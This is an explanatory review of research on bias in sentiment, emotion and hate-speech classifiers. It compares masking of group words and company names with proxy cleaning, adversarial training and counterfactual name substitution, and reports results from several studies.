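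*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss from masking in BERT classifiers fine-tuned on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with a lot of hate speech. Masking the group words lowered F1 for hate speech from 73.3 to 71.2 percent on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 percent on Stormfront. Much as in the earlier result, false alarms on harmless newspaper sentences became more even across groups, and recall became slightly less even.

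Their alternative requires equal scores only where the groups are interchangeable. A language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable the sentence is with its original group word and with each of 76 others. If a substitute makes the sentence less probable, the researchers discard that pair, assuming the sentence draws on something specific to the original group. They train the classifier to give both sentences in each remaining pair equal scores. F1 was 73.3 on Gab and 82.0 on Stormfront, compared with 70.0 and 77.6 when they used every possible swap in non-hateful posts. Taking account of context seems to avoid the loss, though this method requires retraining.

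Even people find it hard to judge when groups are interchangeable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues selected 500 posts in which GPT-2 rated the original group word as the most probable, removed the word and had three annotators choose it from four options. They were right 75 percent of the time, so the rest of a post often reveals the group. But when annotators chose which of two substitutes better preserved a sentence's meaning, they agreed with the language model only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The annotators were members of the research team.

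The two teams disagree about sentiment analysis. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues say group words play no special role in this task, so treating them equally should be safe. Garg and colleagues expect asymmetric counterfactuals there too, but without the convenient split between toxic and non-toxic text. Research on company names suggests that names can matter a great deal to sentiment.

### Hiding company names from a language model

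Financial researchers use language models to judge whether news is good or bad for a company, and then check whether the judgments predict its share price. Many first hide the company's name from the model, mainly because they worry about look-ahead bias. A model trained on text from 2021 may contain information about what happened to a company after a 2019 headline, which makes its predictions look better than they would have been at the time.

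In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) distinguish look-ahead bias from what they call the distraction effect, in which a model's general information about a company interferes with its reading of the text. The distraction effect closely resembles correlation bias when a company's name pushes the judgment in a direction the headline does not support.

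They had GPT-3.5 label each headline as good news, bad news or uncertain. They then replaced the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 label the headlines again. To compare the two sets of labels, they simulated buying a company's shares for one day after good news and betting against them for one day after bad news. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if hiding the names had no effect.

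| Headlines | Period | Original | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | During training period | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | After it | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | During training period | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | After it | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

During the training period, look-ahead bias should have given the original headlines an advantage, but hiding the names improved returns in both collections. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction hurt returns more than look-ahead bias helped them. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 labelled the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad for Allergan, but as good once the name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent at first, but the deal collapsed six months later, and information about the collapse may have influenced the "bad" label.

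The benefit was clearest for large companies, about which GPT-3.5 had probably processed the most text. The Thomson Reuters headlines cover only members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. After the training period, neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level, and the original headlines did better in the web collection.

Higher returns also did not always mean more accurate labels. In the web collection during the training period, the labels pointed the wrong way for 39 percent of the anonymised headlines and 18 percent of the originals. Hiding the names still raised returns because the original labels led to some very costly bets. When the original label was wrong and the anonymised one was neutral, the average loss was 242 basis points, against 97 when the anonymised label was wrong and the original was neutral. Someone measuring public sentiment rather than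 trading might well prefer the original labels because they had fewer errors.

### The cost of missing context

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Anonymization and Information Loss*. Their opening example is a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are another sign of trouble if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but investors may see them as discipline if it is a highly profitable technology company. After anonymisation, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the model cannot tell the two situations apart.

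To exclude look-ahead bias, Wu and colleagues used text from after October 2023, when their models' training data ended. Most of it came from earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with analysts. They anonymised each transcript in two ways. In the first, a program replaced names, numbers, dates and places with placeholders, which affected 19 percent of the text. In the second, a language model masked identifying details and paraphrased the rest where necessary.

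GPT-4o-mini then rated the sentiment of each version. A one-standard-deviation increase in the original sentiment score was associated with a return 2.49 percentage points higher when the market reacted to the call, after adjusting for the returns of similar shares. For both anonymised versions, the figure was 2.33, only about 6 percent lower. When an original and an anonymised score were in the same regression, however, the anonymised score contributed only about 0.8 points, while the original score remained strongly associated with returns.

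News headlines gave a similar result. The original and anonymised scores each predicted returns when used alone, and the anonymised score was only slightly weaker. When both were used together, the original score had a coefficient of 0.31 and the anonymised score had one of 0.13.

The loss was larger in a credit-risk task, where GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade a company within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the original score was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 points when placeholders replaced the details. Leaving only the numbers unmasked raised the figure to 5.8, as did leaving only the names of people and organisations unmasked. Places and other details mattered less.

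Wu and colleagues also investigated what the model did differently. They had it score ten credit-risk factors for each call, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote one passage in support of each score. A comparison of the quotations revealed two changes:

- In evidence displacement, a reason disappears or the model quotes a different passage. On competitive position, only 34 percent of the original reasons kept the same passage after the switch to placeholders, although the number of reasons hardly changed.
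- In interpretive distortion, the model quotes the same passage but gives it a different score.

To divide the loss of predictive power between the two changes, the researchers constructed one score with only the first change and another with only the second, then averaged each change's contribution over the two possible orders of introducing them. Lost or displaced evidence accounted for 40.6 percent of the loss and altered reading for 59.4 percent. The paraphrasing method produced almost the same split.

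The larger share therefore came from passages that were still in the text. This is the "It fell by half" problem, measured on real documents. The altered scores also leaned toward higher risk, with the model rating several factors three to four percentage points riskier when the text contained placeholders. The placeholders themselves, rather than the missing details, may have caused some of that increase.

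### The anonymization gap

Wu and colleagues propose a way to find the documents that anonymisation affects most. Both scores are first standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With R for the original score, A for the anonymised score and ρ for the correlation between them, the anonymization gap of a document is

Gap = |A/ρ − R|

Anonymising weakens scores on average. Dividing by ρ corrects for this, so the gap measures only what is unusual about each document. For the earnings calls, ρ was about 0.85. If a call has an original score of 1 and an anonymised score of 0.85, the gap is 0, because the score shrank by the usual amount. If the anonymised score is −0.17 instead, dividing by ρ gives −0.2, and the gap is |−0.2 − 1|, or 1.2.

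The formula needs no outcome data such as later returns or downgrades, so anyone who has both scores can use it. In the credit-risk task, the anonymised scores predicted downgrades less well where the gap was large. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap weakened their predictive effect by about 37 percent with placeholders and 24 percent with paraphrasing.

A team that masks bias-prone words could compute the same gap for each sentence and have people check the sentences with the largest gaps. But a large gap would not prove that masking had done damage. Wu and colleagues' interpretation depends on the original score already containing everything useful in the anonymised one, whereas teams mask for bias because they think the original score is wrong for some sentences. If masking correctly lowers the anger score of "The governor announced the mandate", that sentence also has a large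 gap.

### Why the financial studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Glasserman and Lin found a clearly significant benefit only in the period that GPT-3.5's training data covered, and they attribute most of the distraction to information about later events. Wu and colleagues drew their main results from later text, where such information cannot interfere. Glasserman and Lin's results for such text are inconclusive.

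The studies also hid different things. Glasserman and Lin removed one company's name and products but left the numbers. They first tried a program from spaCy, a language-processing library, that automatically detects names and other details, but rejected it because it often removed important content from the headlines. Wu and colleagues used a spaCy program that replaced 38 percent of their headline text with placeholders. Their credit-risk results suggest that the numbers matter about as much as the names. Wu and colleagues also used newer models, which may be better at using context or less prone to distraction.

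Both effects can occur in the same data. In Wu and colleagues' sentiment regressions, the anonymised score still added some information to the original score. The names may have sometimes distracted the model, but averaging two imperfect measurements of the same thing also often helps.

In the newest study, hiding company names made almost no difference. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, had a language model answer ten questions about each of 41,640 analysts' reports on American companies, such as whether the analyst expected revenue to grow. They used the answers to distinguish reports in which the analyst had raised the target price from those in which it had been lowered. The AUC was 0.860 whether the company's name was visible or hidden, though Kim and Lim caution that individual scores may still have changed.

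The financial forecasts and the analysts' explanations stayed in the text, so the model still had plenty of context. It may also have inferred some of the masked names from the rest of the report. Mowery's Reddit sentences are much shorter, and a long word list can mask several words in each, which leaves far less context to make up for a hidden word.

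## How does bias get through when the listed words are hidden?

Hiding a word removes its influence on the score, but other words may shift the score in the same direction. The anger classifier from the earlier example has an intercept of −1 and weights of 1.5 for "mandate" and 0.8 for "governor". Suppose it also has a weight of 0.9 for "sheriff". "The governor and the sheriff announced the mandate" then scores 2.2, a 90 percent probability of anger. Masking "mandate" lowers the score to −1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.7, a 67 percent probability. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the sentence as angry either way.

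"Governor" and "sheriff" are proxies here because they carry the same association as the masked word, "mandate", and stay in the text. They have that association because people were angry at governors and sheriffs in the same quarrels. This is not omitted-variable bias, since "mandate" was in the training data when the classifier learned the weights for "governor" and "sheriff". Masking all three words would lower the probability to 27 percent but reduce the sentence to "The it and the it announced the it".

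Bias can get past a word list because the list lacks a word, because unlisted words occur together with the listed ones and act as proxies for them, or because the writing style itself affects the score. Contrastive clustering partly protects against the first two, since it looks for any word strongly linked to a topic and may well list "governor" and "sheriff" too. Still, Mowery's masked classifier wrongly flagged bias-prone sentences about twice as often as non-angry sentences in general. Proxies could explain the difference, but the annotators picked the bias-prone sentences because they could seem angry to a biased reader, so these sentences may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

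### Politicians' names in a Polish model

Even a careful search for names can miss some. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, audited a model their own lab had trained on Polish political posts rated by 20 psychology students. The model predicted valence on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had it score the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then in neutral and political sentences, and calculated how much of the variation in the scores the politicians' party and gender could explain.

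The bare names scored between 42.3 and 56.6. After adjustment for gender, politicians from the centrist opposition coalition scored 5.8 points higher than those from the ruling coalition.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers removed the 459 training texts (out of 7,999) that mentioned any of these politicians and trained a second model on the rest. In the table, the p-value is roughly the chance of getting a fit this good by randomly shuffling the scores among the politicians.

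| What the model scored | Variance explained, original | Variance explained, texts removed | p-value, original | p-value, texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare names | 66.5% | 42.1% | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Names in neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| Names in political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% | 0.018 | 0.202 |

These percentages make the bias look larger than it is, because the regressions cover only 22 politicians and have five explanatory variables (four for party and one for gender). Five random variables would, on average, explain about 24 percent of the variance in 22 scores (5/21). For names in sentences, party and gender therefore explain no more of the variance in the second model's scores than chance would, though with so few politicians a small bias could go unnoticed.

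The 42.1 percent for bare names is well above chance, but much of it seems to come from gender. Women still scored 6.5 points higher than men, while the gap between the centrist and ruling coalitions shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. Only two of the politicians were women, so this is weak evidence about gender in general.

The second model could still have learned about some of the names. The training texts mentioned Jarosław Kaczyński more than any other politician on the list, and tweets about his twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party, stayed in the data. The lab also started from a pretrained Polish language model, which may already have associated some names with praise or blame. Plisiecki and colleagues advise against using this kind of pruning to reduce bias.

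The audit tested pruning, which deletes whole texts before training, including the words around each name, but leaves the names in the text that the finished model scores. It did not test masking at inference. Masking every name would automatically reduce this measure of bias to zero, as with the gendered film reviews, even if real posts contained plenty of other clues to the party. The audit is more useful as a warning about lists, because one of the country's best-known political surnames stayed in the data even though the researchers checked every surname match by hand.

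The researchers think the bias arose because annotators gave lower ratings to texts about politicians they disliked. Annotators could be similarly slanted about policies and ideas, and the researchers warn that more advanced models might become biased toward concepts such as democracy or anarchism. People can refer to a concept in too many ways for a list of words to hide it.

The evidence that the annotators caused the bias is weak, however. Fifteen of the 20 answered a survey about their politics, and in the journal version Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) describe the results as only tentative evidence. They also argue that the texts did not cause the bias, because the average rating of the texts that mentioned a politician explained little of it. But the annotators gave those ratings, so any slant they had should have affected the averages too.

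### Hiding the identity of every word

One response to incomplete lists is to hide the identity of every word. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026) presents a model that receives only an emotional value for each word and the grammatical links between words. It cannot learn that "mandate" goes with anger, because it never receives the word "mandate". Unlike other debiasing methods, this one doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which bias to look for.

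For the same politicians, party and gender explained 7.7 percent of the variance for bare names, 13.5 percent in neutral sentences and 10.3 percent in political ones. All three are below the chance level of 24 percent. But the correlation with the annotators' valence ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.88 for a conventional model.

Political bias fell, but a sentence's score could still depend on whose name was in it. For bare names, the variation in scores that party and gender did not explain was about twice as large as in the original model (a standard error of 6.7 points against 3.4). A separate step estimates the emotional value of each word, and names presumably get values too.

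### Gender without gendered words

Words that accompany the listed ones can reveal what a mask hides. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, measured how much information about gender remains in Wikipedia text after masking. They trained one classifier on the full text to tell whether it was about a man, a woman or neither. They trained another on text without explicitly gendered words such as "her", and a third on text without gendered words or names. These are the percentages of correct answers:

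| Text | About men | About women | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Without gendered words | 86.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Without gendered words or names | 82.1 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 |

Guessing would average 33 percent. Most of the drop from 81.8 to 73.3 percent comes from the neutral texts. For texts about men and women, removing both kinds of word lowered accuracy by only about six points.

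Many ordinary words are more common in biographies of one gender, such as "presiding" and "ordained" in men's and "danced", "modelling" and "pregnant" in women's. Other clues depend on combinations of words. Dinan and colleagues note that "bag" is a disparaging word for an elderly woman only when it follows "old", so a list of single words would have to hide "bag" everywhere or not at all.

This experiment shows that clues to gender remain in masked text, but it doesn't show that a sentiment classifier uses them. Dinan and colleagues trained their classifiers to detect gender from masked text, so the classifiers could learn to rely on whatever clues were left. A sentiment classifier learns to use such clues only if they help it predict sentiment during training. Biographies may also contain more of them than a single social media post. Still, these results mean that a team that hides names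 and pronouns cannot assume it has hidden gender.

### Words that have nothing to do with the person

Language models respond to such clues even when the clues have no connection with the person in question. This is an example of semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt steers the output. For instance, if the prompt says that a man likes yellow, the model may make him a school bus driver. This may be because the model builds a profile of the man from everything it has been told about him. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* by attributing the preference to someone else.

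The study tested 246 irrelevant concepts in prompts of three forms. In one, "Henry likes koalas" came before "Henry's favorite food is". In another, the second sentence was about Michael instead, and the third form used pronouns. A completion counted as leakage if it was closer in meaning to the concept than a completion written without the first sentence. Leakage would occur half the time by chance, but it occurred more often than that in all nine models, even when the sentences were about different people. Four of the models leaked more when the people were different than when the person was the same, so leakage cannot be fully explained by the models building a profile of one person.

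A second experiment applied the idea to gender, using 124 concepts with a stereotypical link to women or men. The prompts came in two versions:

- In the direct version, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store".
- In the indirect version, the concept is only part of the scene, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store".

The models then had to state the person's likely gender. They answered "female" 14.2 percent of the time when the sentence had no gendered concept ("Someone was walking down the street") and 34.8 percent of the time when a female-associated concept was in the background. Averaged over all concepts, the indirect version shifted answers toward the stereotype 73 percent as much as the direct version did.

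Chen and colleagues also examined how likely four of the models were to start the next sentence with words like "She" or "He". The indirect version raised the log-odds of the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average, which nearly doubles the odds. The direct version raised the log-odds by 0.81. The indirect effect was 81 percent as large as the direct one, with a range of 63 to 92 percent across the four models.

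Lists of gendered words usually cover words that describe people, such as "she" or "daughter", but not places associated with one gender. If someone masks "she" in "She walked past a cosmetics store and complained about the traffic", a language model could still guess from the store that the person is a woman. Chen and colleagues did not measure sentiment, so their results do not show whether this guess would change the model's judgment of her mood. Their prompts were also very short, and a single shop might matter less in a longer text with many competing clues. Eight of the nine models they tested were small open-weight ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

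### Recovering the hidden name

Sometimes a model can work out the hidden name from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this with GPT-4o on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls. They first used a language model to mask names, numbers, places and dates, following the same published procedure as one of Wu and colleagues' two methods. They then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

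In one case, the masked statement mentioned a retail network, design centers, delayed shipments and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

The next table gives the share of companies that GPT-4o named correctly. All of these texts predate October 2023, when its training data ends.

| Masked text | Companies | Named correctly |
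|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Opening statement | Large | 65.8% |
| Opening statement | Medium-sized | 40.8% |
| Opening statement | Small | 30.9% |
| A month of headlines | Seven prominent technology companies | 70.0% |
| A single headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% (chance: 1.4%) |

Dates were harder to recover. GPT-4o identified both the quarter and the year for 93 percent of Apple's statements, but for only 2 percent of Meta's and 1 percent of Microsoft's. Across large companies, it got the year right 45 percent of the time.

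A model might recognise a masked text because it memorised the original, or it might infer the company from the content. Results on the monthly sets of headlines suggest that inference is often sufficient. GPT-4o named the company for 28.6 percent of the sets dated after its training data ended, which it could not have memorised, and for 28.0 percent of those from the 21 months before. The later sample is small (133 sets). On single headlines from the later period, its accuracy was close to chance.

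Social media sentences are more like single headlines than earnings calls, so a name on Mowery's list would usually be hard to recover from one masked sentence. A user who gives a language model a whole thread would have much less protection. A model may also have associations with a text's subject even if it can't name anyone in the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of an optimistic 2007 article about housing, which a model might label negative because its training data covered the 2008 crash. Masking the company names would still leave it clear that the article is about housing.

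Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that a failed attempt to recover the company's name proves little, since a different question might have succeeded. A successful attempt proves that the text still identifies the company, but not that the model uses this information when it rates sentiment. Wu and colleagues found little sign of such use in their credit-risk task. If GPT-4o-mini had used what it remembered about the companies' later fortunes, its scores should have predicted downgrades better for calls from before the end of its training data than for later ones. Its predictions for the earlier calls were not significantly better, with or without masking. Wu and colleagues still worry that masking may destroy useful information and offer less protection than researchers expect.

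### When style reveals the writer

These proxies are all words that someone could add to a list, but bias can also depend on how a person writes, whatever the subject. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, call this implicit bias, as opposed to explicit bias toward the groups that a text mentions. In their example, a classifier correctly labels "Yes, I going to be a great guest!" as positive, but labels the same sentence as negative when it begins "Yup, I goin to be", a wording they describe as more common among African Americans.

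To show how this bias can arise, they built a training set of tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad examples and equal numbers of Black and white authors. But four out of five tweets by white authors were happy, and four out of five by Black authors were sad. The classifier was never told who had written a tweet. On new tweets, it made these errors:

| | White authors | Black authors |
|---|---|---|
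| Sad tweets labelled happy | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| Happy tweets labelled sad | 21.3% | 62.8% |

The classifier had treated signs of the writer's race as signs of mood. This is also correlation bias, but the cue is a way of writing rather than a word like "mandate". Liu and colleagues also compared the words that mattered most for predicting mood with those that mattered most for predicting race, and found more overlap when the training data was more imbalanced. When happy and sad tweets were equally common in both groups, the classifier treated the groups much more alike. The experiment used a deliberately extreme imbalance, so the error rates do not show how biased an ordinary classifier would be.

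A list could include "yup" and "goin", but some features of a dialect are not words. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* measured features of African American Vernacular English in tweets, including the omission of "is" in sentences like "She a nurse". An omitted word cannot be masked. The paper also measured the use of "be" for habitual actions, as in "I be out every Friday". Masking "be" would affect almost everyone's sentences, and the dialect's grammar would still be visible.

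Profanity is easier to list, but masking it creates a different problem. The study found that profanity-based features of the dialect were more closely associated with emotion models' predictions than with the judgments of African American annotators who spoke it. Those features include "ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar". Masking the word would remove a misleading cue from such sentences, but it would also remove a useful cue from real insults.

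The models also predicted more anger in Los Angeles neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). Some of that could reflect real differences in mood, but the same models wrongly predicted anger more than twice as often in the dialect as in General American English. That is reason to distrust a map of anger across the city based on their predictions.

### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's posts

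Smirnov and colleagues provide the largest test of bias that depends on the writer. They used 1.7 million self-tagged posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share their feelings. The classifiers received the text but not the writer's gender. The researchers counted a valence error when a classifier labelled a negative mood as positive or the reverse, and left out posts that it labelled as neutral.

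Valence errors were significantly more common for men in all 18 pairings of a classifier with a sentiment, 43 of 45 pairings with an emotion, and 115 of 144 pairings with a mood tag. They were not significantly more common for women in any pairing. The researchers preregistered this analysis. They later added nine language models as an exploratory step and found the same pattern.

The study did not test masking. Some posts may have contained phrases that hint at the writer's gender, such as "my wife", and hiding them might narrow the gap. It probably would not close the gap, which also appeared with dictionary methods. A sentiment dictionary gives a word the same value whoever wrote it and has no learned associations with gender. Its additional errors on men's posts must come from how men express their moods or from what they leave out. Masking only removes words, so it cannot supply missing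 evidence of an emotion and may hide some of the little that is there.

Human readers had the same difficulty. Smirnov and colleagues analysed an older dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, from which its creators had removed the emotion word. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8 percent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 percent for women's.

The gap can distort comparisons between groups that contain different proportions of men. If e is the error rate for women and e + Δ the rate for men, the apparent excess of an emotion among women, when both groups feel it equally often, is

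k = (1 − e)/(1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

If a classifier misses 20 percent of women's sad posts and 28 percent of men's, k is 0.80/0.72 − 1, or 11 percent. An all-female group would then appear 11 percent sadder than an all-male group with the same moods. In the study, k exceeded 10 percent in 48 percent of classifier and mood tag pairs and reached about 50 percent in the worst cases.

Mowery tested masking most thoroughly on anger, which was among the least affected emotions. The average k was 4 percent for posts tagged "annoyed" or "frustrated" and 5 percent for "angry", compared with 24 percent for "excited". The exception was "furious", at 17 percent.

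## What can other remedies do that masking cannot?

Further training can weaken a classifier's link between "mandate" and anger, so a team that can retrain its classifier doesn't have to mask the word. In 2022, Mowery compared masking with one form of this approach, adversarial training, which trains a network to do its task while making some other property hard to recover from its internal representation. The task was to detect anger, and the other property was whether a sentence had a recognisable topic.

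### Training a network to ignore the topic

The network has a shared part, based on the TweetEval version of RoBERTa, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Two small classifiers, called heads, use these numbers. One predicts anger and the other predicts whether the sentence has a topic. Training cycles through three steps:

1. Adjust the shared part and the anger head so that the anger predictions match the annotators' labels.
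2. Adjust only the topic head, so that it detects topics as well as it can.
3. Swap the topic labels and adjust only the shared part, so that the topic head gets its answers wrong.

Suppose the topic head detects the topic of "The governor announced the mandate" from the numbers that represent "mandate". Step 3 changes those numbers until the head fails. In the next round, step 2 trains the head to use the remaining clues, such as "governor", and step 3 weakens those too. Meanwhile, step 1 preserves the information the anger head uses. If training works, the shared part ends up with little information about the topic beyond what helps detect anger.

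BERTopic generates the topic labels, so nobody has to list bias-prone words. Mowery calls the method fully unsupervised for this reason, but only the bias removal is unsupervised. The anger head still needs human-labelled sentences, and the user needs access to the weights.

The topic label is also crude, because Mowery reduced BERTopic's 50 topics, including a miscellaneous one, to "has a topic" or "has none". A network could in principle make sentences with and without a topic look alike overall and still represent vaccines differently from face masks. As a next step, Mowery suggests a head that distinguishes the individual topics.

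### The comparison with masking

The 20,043 annotated sentences came from Reddit posts written between December 2019 and November 2021. Mowery used 60 percent of them for training, 20 percent for development and 20 percent (4,009 sentences) for testing. For the masking condition, a program replaced the 1,029 words on the hand-made list with "it" in the test sentences.

The next table shows results for the simpler version of the network. Accuracy on bias-prone sentences is the share of them that the classifier correctly labelled as not angry.

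| | Overall F1 | Accuracy on bias-prone sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary training, masked input | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training, masked input | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Adversarial training doubled accuracy on bias-prone sentences, while masking raised it by about a quarter. Adding a recurrent layer to the network gave a similar pattern, with accuracies of 0.31, 0.43, 0.60 and 0.54.

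Mowery gives two reasons why retraining should do better than masking. A network can learn that a word is misleading in some contexts and informative in others, while masking treats every use alike. It can also unlearn the influence of words that are only indirectly associated with the bias-prone ones, which masking a list of words leaves in the text. These reasons correspond to the problems of context and proxies, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. One way to find out would have been to check whether the gain was larger in sentences with no listed word.

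Combining masking with adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone. Mowery's explanation is that adversarial training already discourages the network from relying on the obvious bias-prone words that masking hides. This explains why masking would add nothing, but not why accuracy fell by 0.10. Accuracy probably fell because masking replaced words with "it", which removed context the retrained network could use and made the sentences unlike those it was trained on.

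### How firm is the result?

The number of bias-prone test sentences is unclear. The corpus has 263 in total, so a test set with a fifth of the data should have about 53. But Mowery describes the accuracy figures as covering "a subset of 263 bias-prone sentences", without saying whether this includes training sentences.

If the test used only 53 sentences, masking corrected about 5 more than the ordinary classifier, which could easily be chance, and adversarial training corrected about 18 more. If it used all 263, some had probably been in the training data. By this estimate, only about 33 would have been used to train the anger head, because Mowery discarded about four fifths of the non-angry training sentences to balance the classes. The ordinary classifier would have had the same advantage, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the improvement over it.

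The balancing is a more serious problem, because half of the training sentences were angry but only about 17 percent of the full corpus was. If the network's scores were accurate for the balanced data, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of only about 17 percent, and the right threshold for the test data would be about 0.83. The ordinary classifier therefore probably labeled far too many sentences as angry. As in the 2021 study, any change that lowered its scores would have helped on the bias-prone sentences. Mowery doesn't report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain from adversarial training came from a general drop in scores.

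The comparison may also understate what masking can do. Mowery calls the hand-made list an idealised form of masking, but by a similar measure, the automatic lists of 2021 roughly doubled accuracy on bias-prone sentences. Those lists probably also included many ordinary words. The data and classifiers differed, so the studies aren't directly comparable, but the small gain from a list of only bias-prone words fits the suspicion that much of the earlier gain came from lowering scores in general.

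### When the topic carries the emotion

Adversarial training can also remove information that a classifier needs. In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, Wegge and Klinger tested this on datasets in which topics correlate with emotions. In one collection of people's accounts of emotional events, deaths were associated with sadness, alcohol with disgust, accidents with fear and exams with joy. A classifier trained on such data could learn to associate parties with joy and then misread "I did not like my party".

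To measure the effect, they left one topic at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that topic. On ISEAR, the collection of accounts, F1 was 59 on missing topics and 68 on the others. Across five emotion datasets, the average was 62 on missing topics and 66 on the others, so the bias was real but usually small.

They then tried two remedies, the topic-word removal described earlier and gradient reversal. Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training that combines Mowery's second and third steps. The topic head learns normally, but the training signal it passes back to the shared part has its sign flipped. The table gives F1 on topics missing from the training data.

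| Dataset | No remedy | Topic words removed | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (accounts of events) | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| enVENT (accounts of events) | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| enISEAR (accounts of events) | 69 | 54 | 68 |
| Fairy tales | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| SSEC (tweets on disputed subjects) | 46 | 37 | 23 |

Gradient reversal helped on two datasets, made little difference on two and halved the score on the tweets. Removing words never helped when topics were missing from the training data. In one example, a person described the joy of a visit from a fiancée after four months apart. A classifier trained without romantic topics predicted sadness whether or not the topic words were removed, but predicted joy after gradient reversal.

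The tweets most closely match Mowery's problem, since their topics include abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Wegge and Klinger think the classifier relied so heavily on topic that removing it left too little other evidence of emotion. Mowery's F1 barely changed, perhaps because the yes-or-no topic label removed less information. Mowery also warns that the network may unlearn useful features, and proposes giving topic less weight in training to limit this. The 2022 experiments all gave topic and anger equal weight.

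### Hiding the proxies during training

A retrained classifier can also learn less from proxies if they are masked in its training data. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, masked identity words in BERT's fine-tuning data along with the words that most often accompany them. If a team removes only "mandate", training can shift its weight onto "governor", and masking both words avoids this.

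They selected proxies by normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

nPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / (−log p(x, y))

Normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is 1 for two words that always occur together, 0 for unrelated words and −1 for words that never occur together. If one word is in 2 percent of comments, another is in 0.5 percent and both are in 0.2 percent, they occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, and their nPMI is about 0.48. Panda and colleagues masked every word whose nPMI with any identity word exceeded a cut-off, which they chose on validation data.

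The table shows a toxicity classifier's false alarms, averaged over identity groups. It also shows the typical gap between men and women in how often a second classifier recognised their occupation from a biography.

| Masked in the training data | False alarms, template sentences | False alarms, real comments | Gender gap, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 3.6% | 14.5 points |
| Random words (30%) | 7.7% | 4.9% | 11.0 points |
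| Identity words | 7.7% | 3.4% | 10.3 points |
| Identity words and proxies | 1.8% | 1.7% | 8.8 points |

For toxicity, hiding only the identity words did almost nothing, but hiding the proxies as well cut false alarms by half or more. The row for random words, a kind of control that Mowery's studies lack, shows that this improvement depended on which words were hidden. For occupations, by contrast, hiding random words achieved more than half of the total reduction.

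The method has the same difficulty with expressive words as others based on co-occurrence. The words most strongly tied to "gay" in these comments included slurs and "racist", so the training data lost some real signs of abuse, though accuracy on the real comments fell only from 98.4 to 98.1 percent. Panda and colleagues note that the method can't distinguish "gay" as an identity from "gay" as an insult, or find proxies that consist of several words.

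### Replacing a name with many others

People who use someone else's classifier need a remedy that doesn't change it. *BiasHeal* (Yang, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes one that requires only a sentiment classifier's predictions and their confidence scores. It replaces a name with many others instead of hiding it.

The program finds the names and pronouns in a text and makes 30 copies with men's names and 30 with women's, changing the pronouns to match. If the text has only pronouns, it makes one copy for each gender. The classifier then labels every copy. If the share of positive labels differs between the male and female copies by more than a set threshold, the program treats the original prediction as biased. It replaces that prediction with one calculated from the copies, such as the majority label, so the new label doesn't depend on the name in the original text.

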